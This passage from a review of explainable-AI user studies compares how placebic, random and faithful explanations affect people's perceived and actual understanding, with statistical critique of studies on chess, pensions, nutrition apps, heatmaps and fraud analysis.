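1. The crowd workers spent about five minutes with the model's predictions and no explanations. The moderated group skipped this step.
2. Everyone explored a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests for up to ten minutes. Red cells raised the predicted risk and blue cells lowered it. People could load more requests or invent their own.
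3. They wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model made its predictions.
4. They answered eight questions about what the model would predict.
5. They saw their score, with the model's answers and explanations.

After each step, they rated their understanding on a seven-point scale. The researchers had explained beforehand what levels 1, 4 and 7 meant.

| Average rating after | Moderated group | Crowd workers |
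|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the score | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the test questions had five possible answers and two had three, so guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers out of eight (6/5 + 2/3). The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the crowd workers 2.66. Both groups had learned something about the model, but less than they thought. After seeing their scores, 72 of the 107 crowd workers lowered their ratings.

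Writing an account lowered ratings significantly only in the moderated group, who also spent longer writing. Answering the test questions had little effect on ratings in either group until people saw their results. A rating given after that is partly a reaction to the score, so the tester should ask for ratings right after people finish with the explanations, before giving the test. In the pension study, people gave their ratings at the end, after seeing their errors on each test question. Those with smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session and rated the explanations as more helpful, whichever kind they had received.

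Chromik and colleagues had no group that received placebic or random explanations, so their study cannot show how much of the perceived understanding came from the content of the explanations. The crowd workers' ratings of their own understanding rose by 0.42 points when they got explanations, but by then they had also spent more time with the model. Their average rating was already above the middle of the scale before they saw any explanation.

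### Confidence and accuracy

More recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four programs to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, going after energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. One hundred people saw explanations of the programs' play and chose which of the four goals each program had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

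| Explanation | Correct answers | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the program playing from a similar position | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next move | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but with the sentence they did little better than guessing. They rated the reward forecast lowest, though it produced the second-best accuracy. Confidence in an answer was a useful guide to accuracy only with the video, where people were right 60% of the time when very confident and 31% when unconfident. With the sentence, only 21% of the 48 answers they felt very confident about were right.

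The comparison is a little unfair to the sentence and the saliency map, which describe only the next move, not a long-term goal. Each person also answered only four questions per explanation. In optional comments at the end, several people wrote that the task or the explanations had confused them, although Towers and colleagues had not asked directly about confusion.

### When two ratings count as equal

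The placebo prediction is that random and real explanations will get about the same ratings. An ordinary significance test cannot establish this, because a study with few participants can easily miss a real difference. In the chess study, satisfaction did not differ significantly between the 32 people who got placebic explanations and the 35 who got informative ones. That result does not justify Shymanski and colleagues' conclusion that users were equally satisfied.

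An equivalence test can support a claim of sameness. Before seeing the data, the tester must choose a margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Two one-sided tests, one for each direction, then check whether the data rule out a difference as large as the margin. If both succeed at the 5% level, the tester can say that the difference is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

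The pension study used this method, with 63 people per group and a margin of half a point on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the program was equivalent for placebic and informative explanations. The tests showed neither a difference nor equivalence in ratings of how much the explanations had helped.

### A worked example

Suppose the bank runs the study with all four groups and gets the following results. The numbers are invented. The test has equal numbers of approvals and refusals, so guessing scores 50%.

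| Group | Perceived understanding (1 to 5) | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.8 | 50% |
| Placebic | 3.7 | 50% |
| Random | 3.5 | 48% |
| Faithful | 3.9 | 65% |

Compared with no explanation, faithful explanations raised perceived understanding by 1.1 points and test scores by 15 percentage points. The placebic letters raised perceived understanding by 0.9 points without raising test scores. Accurate content therefore accounts for only 0.2 points of the gain in perceived understanding, but for all of the gain in test scores. Without the placebic letters, the bank might well have attributed the whole gain in perceived understanding to what people had learned.

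In this example, people who got random letters rated their understanding 0.2 points lower than people who got placebic ones, but 0.7 points higher than people who got no explanation. Both predictions are partly right, but getting an explanation raised people's sense of understanding much more than the wrong factors lowered it. The people who got random letters felt that they understood more than people who got no explanation, but they did no better on the test.

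Whether the bank can call the placebic and faithful ratings equivalent depends on the margin and the size of the study. Suppose the margin is 0.4 points, a tenth of the scale's range, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. With 100 people per group, the standard error of the 0.2-point difference is √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.48 and includes zero, so the difference is not significant. The 90% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.43, slightly beyond the margin, so the bank cannot claim equivalence either.

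With 400 people per group, the standard error halves to about 0.07. The 95% interval is 0.06 to 0.34, and the 90% interval is 0.08 to 0.32. The difference is now statistically significant and smaller than the margin, so the bank could report that accurate content raises perceived understanding, but by less than the amount it had decided would matter.

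## Results with explanations that say nothing

The placebo prediction is that an empty explanation raises perceived understanding, and does so about as much as a real one. At least six experiments since 2019 can test both claims because they compared empty explanations with real explanations and with no explanation. The evidence is mixed on whether empty explanations raise perceived understanding. No experiment has shown that they raise it about as much as real ones do, though one has shown this for satisfaction.

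### A nutrition app without an algorithm

Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kilograms in three months and disliked salad. Participants typed her details into a phone app, which recommended one meal and two alternatives for each of breakfast, lunch and dinner. The app was a mock-up with prepared recommendations, and the researchers made salad the recommended lunch to conflict with her tastes.

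Ten people used the app without explanations. Ten got placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten got "real" explanations, which described how the app used age, weight and height to calculate things like a minimum calorie intake. These also gave the system's level of certainty about a recommendation. At the end, everyone rated their agreement with a list of statements on a five-point scale.

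| Number of people out of 10 who | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| strongly agreed that they had understood it | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eiband and colleagues described the answers without testing them for significance because the groups were so small. Two people felt they understood without an explanation, compared with 8 who were given a placebic one. If the explanations made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.02 by Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small counts. This supports the first part of the placebo prediction.

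The second part is harder to judge. The difference between 8 people in the placebic group and 6 in the real group could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.63). But this does not show that the two kinds of explanation are equivalent, since a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 19 percentage points in favour of the real explanations to 59 points in favour of the placebic ones. The real explanations also did not differ significantly from no explanation (6 against 2, p = 0.17). With only ten people per group, that is more likely an accident than a sign that empty explanations help people feel they understand and real ones do not.

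Counting everyone who agreed also doesn't show how strongly they agreed. Four people in the real group strongly agreed that they had understood, compared with none in the placebic group. On the five-point scale, ratings average slightly higher with a real explanation (4.0) than with a placebic one (3.8), and 2.8 with no explanation.

The two groups had different reasons for their choices, although four people in each chose salad and it may look as if they treated an empty reason like a real one. In the real group, the four who chose salad pointed to the system's high certainty. Five others noticed the same figure but thought the advantage over the alternatives was too small to override the mother's tastes, so all nine were using the content of the explanation. In the placebic group, the four who chose salad wanted the best result for the mother, three others knew that the app promised a better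 result but respected her tastes, and three said they had too little information to ignore her tastes. At least those last three seem to have noticed that the explanation was missing something.

The placebic text was also not completely empty. Users read that they would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is empty, but the text still promises a better result, which seven of the ten people in that group mentioned when they explained their choice. Some of the effect on the choice of meals may therefore come from this promise. Some of the real explanations, meanwhile, contained little information. For the diet goal, the real explanation was that the app would take the goal into account for the meal plan and nutritional values, and the placebic one was that the app would adjust the plan accordingly.

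All the participants had a background in information technology, so they may have felt that they understood the app because they could probably guess how one like it would work. No one could check whether they did understand it, because there was no algorithm to understand. Eiband and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other people or to riskier decisions, and suggest testing medical systems next. They worry that companies could use empty explanations to deceive users, but also suggest that an app could use them as placeholders until it has enough data about a new user to give real ones.

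### What people learned from empty explanations

Shymanski and colleagues ran two larger experiments on learning tasks, which let them compare how people rated the explanations with how much people learned from them. In the chess study, they recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers practised on up to ten puzzles about forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one. When they made a wrong move, the program recommended a better one. For one recommended move, the placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous" and the informative one was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The workers then tried up to five test puzzles without help.

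The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so solving one in two moves and 50 seconds would earn 0.1. In the pension study, which had 189 participants, Shymanski and colleagues measured error as the number of years between the claiming age a person chose and the best one.

| Group | Chess: practice score | Chess: test score | Pension: practice error | Pension: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
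| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

People given placebic explanations had the best chess scores in practice and the worst in the test. Their practice scores were significantly higher than those of people given no explanations, and their test scores were significantly lower than those of people given informative ones. For someone who solves every puzzle in two moves, the gap in test scores is equivalent to taking about 48 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the placebic explanations gave people confidence in the program and in themselves, which helped only while the program was there to correct them. This is a guess, since the survey had no questions about confidence.

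The chess figures are also less reliable than they look. The researchers excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people did not finish them, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. The remaining 208 attempts came from 70 people, and the analysis appears to compare attempts rather than people. If it treated several attempts by one person as independent, the differences will seem more certain than they are.

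The pension study is stronger evidence. Participants moved sliders to choose when single people and couples should claim, using a table of those people's ages, lifespans and benefit amounts. After each practice answer, everyone saw the best ages and their own errors, and two of the groups also got explanations. The placebic explanation for someone who should wait until 70 was that claiming then "produces the most benefits in the long run". The informative one added that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments. Both kinds of explanation were about the same length, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

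In the test, people who had read informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than people who had read placebic ones. An equivalence test showed that errors with placebic explanations and with no explanation differed by less than half a year, so people learned practically nothing from the placebic ones. People who had read informative explanations also made smaller errors than people who had read none, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). They did earn significantly larger bonuses. Answers that were off by four or more years earned no bonus, so the payments mainly rewarded answers that were nearly right.

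Most of the gap between the informative and placebic groups had already appeared during practice. People read an explanation after every scenario, so the informative ones could have started to help early. But participants did not take a test before they began, so some of the gap may come from chance differences between the groups.

### How they rated them

Neither study bore out Shymanski and colleagues' expectation that any explanation would satisfy people more than none.

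In the chess study, the groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of satisfaction with the practice section, satisfaction with the program, or the "explanatory power" of its messages. The differences were small, and people who got no explanations were apparently the most satisfied. The abstract still presents the study as showing that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality, although the discussion section acknowledges that the data do not support this.

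The pension study gives clearer evidence because its groups were larger and the researchers tested for equivalence. All three groups rated their satisfaction with the practice section, and the average for placebic explanations fell between the other two. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the study's other satisfying features were enough to hide any benefit. For example, people could see the right answer after every decision, which probably made an extra sentence matter less than it would in a letter from a bank.

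The results for the other two ratings differ. Satisfaction with the program narrowly passed the equivalence test (p = 0.048), although the published statistics imply that the averages for placebic and informative explanations differed by only about 0.06 points. Two of the three statements in this rating were about enjoying the program and enjoying working with it, and only one mentioned explanations. A high score is therefore weak evidence that people felt they understood anything.

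The rating of explanatory power is closer to perceived understanding, since it includes whether the explanations helped people understand the scenarios better. Informative explanations scored about 0.4 points higher on this rating. The 95% interval, from roughly −0.1 to 1.0, includes both zero and differences large enough to matter. The usual summary, that people were equally satisfied with empty and informative explanations, is correct for satisfaction with the program but does not extend to the feeling of having understood, for which the data lean towards the informative explanations.

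In the chess study, the researchers predicted that this rating would show people recognising that informative explanations explain more. After it did not, they predicted that people in the pension study would not recognise this. The pension ratings do not clearly support either prediction.

### Whether people wrote the system's rules

Liu (2021), in *In AI We Trust?*, measured something closer to perceived understanding. In the online experiment, 491 people used a website that was supposedly an AI system for detecting fake news or assessing personality. They were told either that people had written the system's rules or that it had learned them from data. Each also got no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. Combined with the two tasks, these conditions made 12 groups of about 41 people.

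The main measure was uncertainty about the system. Aquilino, Bisconti and Marchetti measured uncertainty the same way in *Trust in AI*, which lists the six questions they adopted. People rate how confident they are that they can predict what the system will do and explain why it gives a certain output, and how well they feel they know it. Someone who reports little uncertainty is in effect reporting that they understand the system well.

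Liu found that explanations reduced uncertainty and raised trust, though by different mechanisms for systems with rules that people wrote and systems that learn from data. According to the Shymanski pension paper, placebic explanations had these benefits only when people thought of the source as human rather than a machine. In Liu's design, the systems differed in who made the rules, not in who gave the explanation. If the pension paper's summary is right, the first part of the placebo prediction holds for systems with human-written rules and fails for systems that learn from data, as most current AI systems do. This may be because an empty sentence about a human-made rule still implies that someone had a reason for it, while the same sentence about a learned rule doesn't.

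According to the pension paper, Lee and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern when they studied reactions to the removal of readers' comments from a news website. Placebic explanations made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. A real explanation did make people less suspicious that an AI moderator had political motives. This again suggests that people want more from a machine than something that sounds like a reason, though suspicion of political motives is very different from understanding.

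### Whether the user wants an explanation at all

Some people may prefer no explanation. In *The Drawback of Insight* (2024), Pias, Akter and colleagues showed about 224 American adults 60 blurred photographs of objects, each with a label that supposedly came from an AI classifier. Some people saw only the label, such as "This is a trophy". Others also saw a placebic explanation, "because it looks like a trophy", or a meaningful one, "because it has a gold-colored cup and a white square base". Participants rated how much they agreed with each label on a seven-point scale.

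The effect depended on the user. People who were less comfortable with technology agreed more with the labels when they saw no explanation than when they saw either kind. The same was true of people who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant emotions. People who scored low on neuroticism agreed about equally in all three groups. Pias and colleagues suggest that extra text can overwhelm some users, and recommend not showing those users explanations.

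For these users, the first part of the placebo prediction fails, because an empty reason lowered agreement. The results give some support to the second part, though. Compared with no explanation, the effect of a placebic explanation on agreement rose by 0.21 points for each extra point of comfort with technology, and the effect of a meaningful explanation rose by 0.27. For each extra point of neuroticism, the effects fell by 0.15 and 0.13 respectively. So the two kinds of explanation had similar effects on similar people, as one would expect if people reacted more to the presence of a reason than to its content. The researchers did not test whether the two were equivalent.

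Agreement is a poor measure of perceived understanding in this experiment. Someone who can make out the trophy will agree with the label whatever she thinks of the classifier. A fifth of the labels were wrong, so more agreement was not always better. The meaningful explanations were plausible but not faithful, since the classifier was simulated. The researchers wrote them from features that 60 other people had mentioned when identifying the same blurred pictures.

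Later papers have oversimplified the result. The pension paper cites it as showing that placebic explanations strongly improved agreement, but the published findings are about differences between users, and agreement fell in some groups. The pension paper's one-sentence accounts of Liu's and Lee's experiments may also be oversimplified, so the apparent difference between human and machine sources needs further checking.

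### Why these results do not cover random explanations

None of the six experiments had a group that got random explanations, and the placebic texts are a poor guide to how people would have reacted to random ones. "This move is the most advantageous" fits every move that a good chess program recommends. With a random explanation, a player would have read, for example, that a move forks the king and rook when it didn't, and could have seen the error by looking at the board. In the pension study, people might have been told to claim late because of a short lifespan, next to a table that listed a long one. With ten practice scenarios, they would have had several chances to notice.

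Users of the nutrition app would have had much less information for judging random explanations. If the app had attributed the salad to the mother's height and then the fish to her age, they could not have checked either claim, and they had only three meals to choose. Random explanations might have worked as well there as the placebic ones. The same explanation method could therefore confuse people in one task and satisfy them in another, and the results with placebic explanations don't show which tasks would have which effect.

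Users might rate a random explanation lower than a sentence that says nothing, because the random one contains wrong details, or higher, because those details make it seem more informative.

*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2023) came closer to testing random text. Half of the 80 participants got explanations that a language model had written around a randomly chosen line from a song. The other half got no explanation, so the study did not compare random explanations with placebic or faithful ones. The researchers also left the questions about understandability out of their questionnaire.

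## Results with random and misplaced highlights

A random or misplaced explanation contains specific claims that can be wrong, so users have a chance to notice the errors. Researchers have made such explanations by shifting the highlights along a curve, scattering them over a photograph, marking words at random and making up the weights in a chart. People mostly rated these explanations lower than real ones, which fits the prediction that random explanations confuse users. But in the experiment that measured both actual and perceived understanding, people almost entirely lost the ability to predict the system, while their sense of understanding it fell much less.

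### Heatmaps in the wrong place

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled exactly how wrong each explanation was. They showed 200 people a series of jagged curves, each overlaid with a heatmap, and asked whether an AI system would label the curve A or B. No real AI system produced the labels. The researchers built each curve from random ups and downs, then added a peak for class A or a valley for class B that took up 15% of the curve's length. The random part had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so it was hard to tell which one mattered without the heatmap.

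A fully correct heatmap highlighted the added peak or valley. The peak or valley could be anywhere on the curve, and the colours were the same for both classes, so people had to look at the highlighted stretch and work out that peaks meant A and valleys meant B. For three of the four groups, the researchers slid the highlighted region left or right until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the true one, without changing the heatmap's colours or smoothness.

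Each person saw only one kind of heatmap. They made 20 practice predictions and saw the system's label after each. In the forward simulation test, they predicted the system's labels for 20 new curves, with heatmaps but without feedback. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy | Above chance | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 19.0 points | 14 of 51 |
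| 85% | 62.5% | 12.5 points | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4.4 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2.5 points | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower with 70% and 55% overlap than with fully correct heatmaps (100% overlap). The difference between 85% and 100% is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Going from 70% to 55% made little difference, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a loss of 10 points or more. They suspect a threshold between 100% and 70%, but four levels of overlap are too few to locate it.

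Some people worked out the rule and others did not, which the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the test right, while many others stayed near chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 75%, so the main effect of misplacing the heatmap was to eliminate high scores.

The shifted heatmap was almost useless even though it covered 55% of the right region. One possible reason is that it covered the rising side of some peaks and the falling side of others. Someone who studied the highlighted stretch carefully would then see slopes with no consistent relation to the label. When asked what pattern the system used, many people named the trend of the curve, its variability or the position of the highlights.

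### How far the feeling of understanding fell

After the test, participants rated five statements that Baer and colleagues had adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI system works, compared with 40% with 70% overlap and 37% with 55% overlap.

Between the best and worst heatmaps, accuracy fell from 19 percentage points above chance to 2.5, a drop of nearly 90%. The share of people who felt they understood fell from 59% to 37%, a drop of just over a third. This 22-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 3 to 41 points, so the confusion prediction is right about the direction of the effect. But the drop was too small to reflect how little people had learned.

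The two losses are not fully comparable. The accuracy figure excludes what people would get right by guessing, but the figure for perceived understanding includes everyone who would have agreed that they understood without seeing a heatmap. Their number is unknown because every group saw one. In Eiband and colleagues' nutrition app, 2 of the 10 people without an explanation agreed that they had understood the algorithm. If the share here were also 20%, the heatmaps' contribution to perceived understanding would have fallen from 39 points to 17, a loss of 56%. If it were 30%, the loss would be 76%, not far from the loss in accuracy.

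The measures can also be compared without this baseline. In the 55% group, more than a third of people said they understood the system, but none of them predicted more than 75% of its labels. They said this after 20 practice trials had shown them how often they were wrong. Even with fully correct heatmaps, 59% felt they understood, but only 45% scored 80% or higher.

The heatmaps in this study were also far from random. A region of that size placed at random on the curve would cover about a sixth of the true one on average, compared with more than half for the worst heatmaps people saw. A random heatmap might have lowered ratings further, because the highlights would often fall on a stretch with no feature. It might also have made no difference, since people had no way to check where the highlights belonged. The curves were deliberately abstract to keep prior knowledge out of the experiment,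 whereas a loan applicant has some idea of what should matter to a bank.

The study also cannot show whether bad heatmaps distracted people or just failed to help them, because it lacked a group that saw no heatmap. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) included such a group in three image experiments. Participants studied images with the model's labels, then predicted its labels for new images without explanations. Some had studied the images with no map, some with a real saliency map, and some with a map of whatever stands out to the eye, computed without the model. About 30 people saw each type of map in each experiment.

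| Average accuracy over three tests | No map | Map that ignores the model | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% |
| Leaves from two plant families | 75.2% | 76.7% | 82.6% |
| Two kinds of fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 53.7% |

Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their evidence is weak. On the leaves, people did slightly better with a map made without the model than with no map, and on the foxes the differences between groups were not significant. Harm is most plausible for the huskies and wolves, because that model relied on the background, such as snow, and a map of what stands out in the image would probably draw attention to the animal. The experiments measured how well people predicted the model, not how well they felt they understood it, so they cannot supply the baseline that Baer and colleagues' ratings lack.

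### Ratings, scores and rules

Average ratings may be too generous, and Baer and colleagues' data also give the bank little reason to think that the people who rate their understanding highest are the ones who understand most. The five ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83), but none had an average correlation above 0.24 with test scores. As in Naveed and colleagues' study, people seem to have based all their ratings on one overall impression.

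The correlations between ratings and scores were somewhat stronger with fully correct heatmaps, ranging from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other three groups, most correlations were close to zero. With about 50 people, a correlation below roughly 0.28 is compatible with no relationship.

That result is less surprising than it looks for the worst heatmaps. If 48 people guessed on 20 questions, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The standard deviation in the 55% group was 12.5, so almost all the variation could be luck, and ratings of understanding couldn't be expected to correlate with it. The 85% group is more informative because its scores varied more (17.9 points) and some people did very well, yet most of the ratings were still unrelated to the scores.

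Baer and colleagues also split the group with fully correct heatmaps by test score. The correlations were 0.21 to 0.33 among the 23 people who scored at least 80%, and −0.15 to 0.10 among the other 28. Both groups are too small to support firm conclusions, and splitting people by the score one wants to explain distorts the correlations. If the pattern is real, ratings are least useful for identifying people who failed to understand.

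Some people could predict what the system would do without being able to say how it worked. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Conversely, only 8 of the 17 people in the 85% group who named the right rule scored 80% or higher.

Part of this mismatch may come from the measurement. The shape of an abstract curve is hard to describe in a sentence or two, and the researchers may have counted a passing mention of "peaks" as the right rule. Two people coded the answers independently and agreed on 86.5% of them before discussing the rest. Another 23 participants, spread across all four groups, described only the heatmap, not the curve under it. They may not have understood what the highlights were for.

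Forward simulation and a question about the rule therefore test different abilities, and it matters which one users need. A loan officer who only has to anticipate the system's decisions could do so without knowing the rule. But if she has to explain refusals to applicants, she could predict every refusal and still give the wrong reason.

### When people also see the system's answer

Most users of AI systems do not have to predict the system's output, because they see it next to the explanation. Chu, Roy and Andreas studied this situation in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), with maps that really were random. They recruited 1,058 people on Mechanical Turk to guess the ages of people in photographs. Most participants saw the model's guess beside the photograph, and some also saw a saliency map. Each condition had about 83 participants, who each made about ten guesses.

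There were three kinds of saliency map. The real ones came from the model that made the guess and mostly highlighted eyes, wrinkles, nose and mouth. The second kind came from a flawed model. The researchers had changed the brightness of the backgrounds in its training photographs according to the person's age, so the model learned to use the background as a clue. Its maps often highlighted both the face and the wall behind it.

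To make each random map, a program picked a spot near the edge of the picture, scattered 50 points around it and turned them into soft blobs of colour. These maps did not depend on the photograph or on any model, and they mostly missed the face. All three kinds of map appeared with the same model's guesses, so only the explanation differed.

| What people saw besides the photograph | Average error | Rating of the explanations (1 to 7) |
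|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 years | – |
| The model's guess | 8.4 years | – |
| The guess and a real map | 8.0 years | 5.37 |
| The guess and a flawed model's map | 8.5 years | 5.05 |
| The guess and a random map | 8.7 years | 4.71 |

Seeing the model's guess made people more accurate, but adding a map of any kind did not significantly change their accuracy or how closely they followed the model. People shown random maps gave answers 0.5 years further from the model's guess than people who saw only the guess. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 years closer to 1.5 years further, so a sizeable loss of trust is still possible.

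Random maps scored 0.66 points lower than real ones on the seven-point rating, but their average was still above the midpoint. Chu and colleagues call the differences small and conclude that explanations had no significant effect on understanding. Their figures suggest, however, that people did react to the content. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a gap of 0.66 between groups of 83 would be almost three standard errors, so the difference is probably real. Even so, the random maps scored much higher than one might expect for blobs in the corner of a photograph.

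The ratings are hard to interpret because participants gave a single answer to two questions: "How easy to understand were the AI's explanations? Did the explanations seem reasonable?" A map with a blob in the corner is easy to read but unreasonable, so a person could justify almost any score. Both questions are also about the explanation, not the model. Someone could find a map clear and have no idea how the model guesses ages, or dismiss the map and still feel that she understands the model. People who saw no map could not answer, so there is no baseline here either.

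In their comments, some participants said the highlights looked wrong. One person shown random maps gave the model's guess little weight because it "looked like the model was picking inaccurate locations". Another thought the model was bad at finding faces but followed its guesses anyway because the ages seemed mostly right. One person who saw the flawed model's maps called them "totally out of whack, like on the wall".

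The first of these people noticed the mismatch but drew the wrong conclusion. The model based its guesses on faces, but the participant took the random map as a true report of what the model used and blamed the model for it. Such mistakes may not be rare. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) mentions an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which meaningless explanations hindered people's perception of how well a system performed.

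Others may hardly have looked at the maps. Participants spent an average of 5.2 seconds per photograph with the model's guess alone and 5.9 seconds when there was also a real map. The instructions explained how to read the maps and asked people to consider them, but an extra 0.7 seconds is not much time to do so. The average error was 8.0 years both with the real maps and with a cartoon robot named Pat, which contained no information about the model.

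Random highlights had a clearer effect on agreement when people could not judge the answer for themselves. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. In each condition, 80 people judged 20 reviews each. Without help, people were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the model was right 87% of the time.

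Some participants saw only the model's verdict. Others also saw the ten words with the largest weights in the model highlighted in shades of blue. Another group saw ten words highlighted at random instead. People agreed with the model in 78.7% of cases with the real highlights and 73.4% with the random ones, both significantly more than with the verdict alone.

People who saw only the model's verdict were right 61.9% of the time, while the model was right 87% of the time. If they followed its right and wrong verdicts at similar rates, they must have followed it in about 66% of cases. By this estimate, random highlights raised agreement with the model by about 7 percentage points and real ones by about 13. Random highlights therefore had more than half the effect of real ones, without any accurate content. Lai and Tan emphasise that the gap between real and random highlights goes beyond a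 placebo effect.

In the same study, an accuracy figure that should not have reassured anyone had a similar effect. People agreed with the model more often after reading that it was about 50% accurate than after reading nothing about its accuracy. The increase disappeared when they also read that this meant being right 5 times out of 10. Many participants seem to have taken the percentage as a sign of quality without working out what it meant.

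Random highlights raised agreement for the hotel reviews but, if anything, lowered it for the photographs. This could be because people know that age shows in the face, so a highlighted wall looks wrong, while few know which words give away a fake review, so any highlighted word might look like a clue. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in the kind of answer, the accuracy of the model and the way they measured agreement.

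Someone who would otherwise be guessing is sensible to follow a model that is 87% accurate, whether or not she understands it. Lai and Tan's result shows that random content can be persuasive. They asked participants to estimate their own performance but not how well they understood the model, so we don't know whether participants felt that they knew how it worked.

### A random control that beat guessing

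In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020), people who used random explanations scored above chance on one of two data sets. They should have scored at chance if the explanations contained no information. The reason they did better is useful for anyone designing a control group.

The 796 participants compared pairs of models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings. For each pair, they saw both models' predictions for the same listing, how far off each prediction was, and a bar chart of the features that each model supposedly relied on. They had to choose the model that would be more accurate on new listings. One model had learned from listings in New York and the other from Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, where the New York model was better.

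Some of the charts showed the actual weights of a linear model, in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The linear models were ridge and lasso, two common types that keep the weights small in different ways. Other charts showed SHAP values for a black-box model. The random charts looked the same, but a program had generated their weights at random. The smaller data set had 19 numerical features, such as the number of bedrooms. The larger one had eight more, such as the type of room.

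| Source of the weights | Smaller data set | Larger data set | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |

Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with random charts ignored them and chose the model whose prediction was closer to the true price of the listing on the screen. That model was the right choice for 5 of the 10 listings in the smaller data set and 6 of the 10 in the larger one, so always choosing it would score 50% and 60%, almost exactly what the random groups scored. The instructions had warned that the model that was closer on one listing would not necessarily be better overall. Dinu and colleagues add that only a further experiment could confirm their explanation.

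The random group shows how well people can do with everything on the screen except a meaningful explanation. On the larger data set, they scored about 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People given SHAP explanations scored 19.5 percentage points above guessing there, but 9.3 points above the random group. The lasso charts seem slightly helpful compared with guessing, but people who saw them scored 5.9 points lower than the random group, and people who saw the ridge charts scored 13.5 points lower. People who saw real weights may have relied on them instead of a shortcut that happened to work.

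Even this comparison may overstate SHAP's benefit, because its two models were easier to tell apart. On the larger data set, the New York and Los Angeles models scored 0.65 and 0.29 on the test listings in the SHAP condition, compared with 0.61 and 0.46 for ridge. On the smaller one, the ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, so people were trying to pick the better of two models that performed almost equally well. Isolating the value of the explanation requires a separate random control for each method, with the same models, listings and displayed errors.

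The same problem arises at the bank, where people can predict some decisions from the applications alone. If the group with random letters scores 60%, the bank should compare the score of the group with real letters to 60%, not 50%.

Dinu and colleagues did not directly measure perceived understanding, since participants rated only their confidence in each choice. But their results show that a good score with an explanation on the screen does not prove that the explanation contributed to it.

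### Professionals who saw many random explanations

The participants in these experiments were mostly online workers doing an unfamiliar task for a few minutes. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with three professional fraud analysts doing their usual task. The analysts decided whether to approve a credit card purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. They saw details of the purchase and, in most conditions, a model's fraud score.

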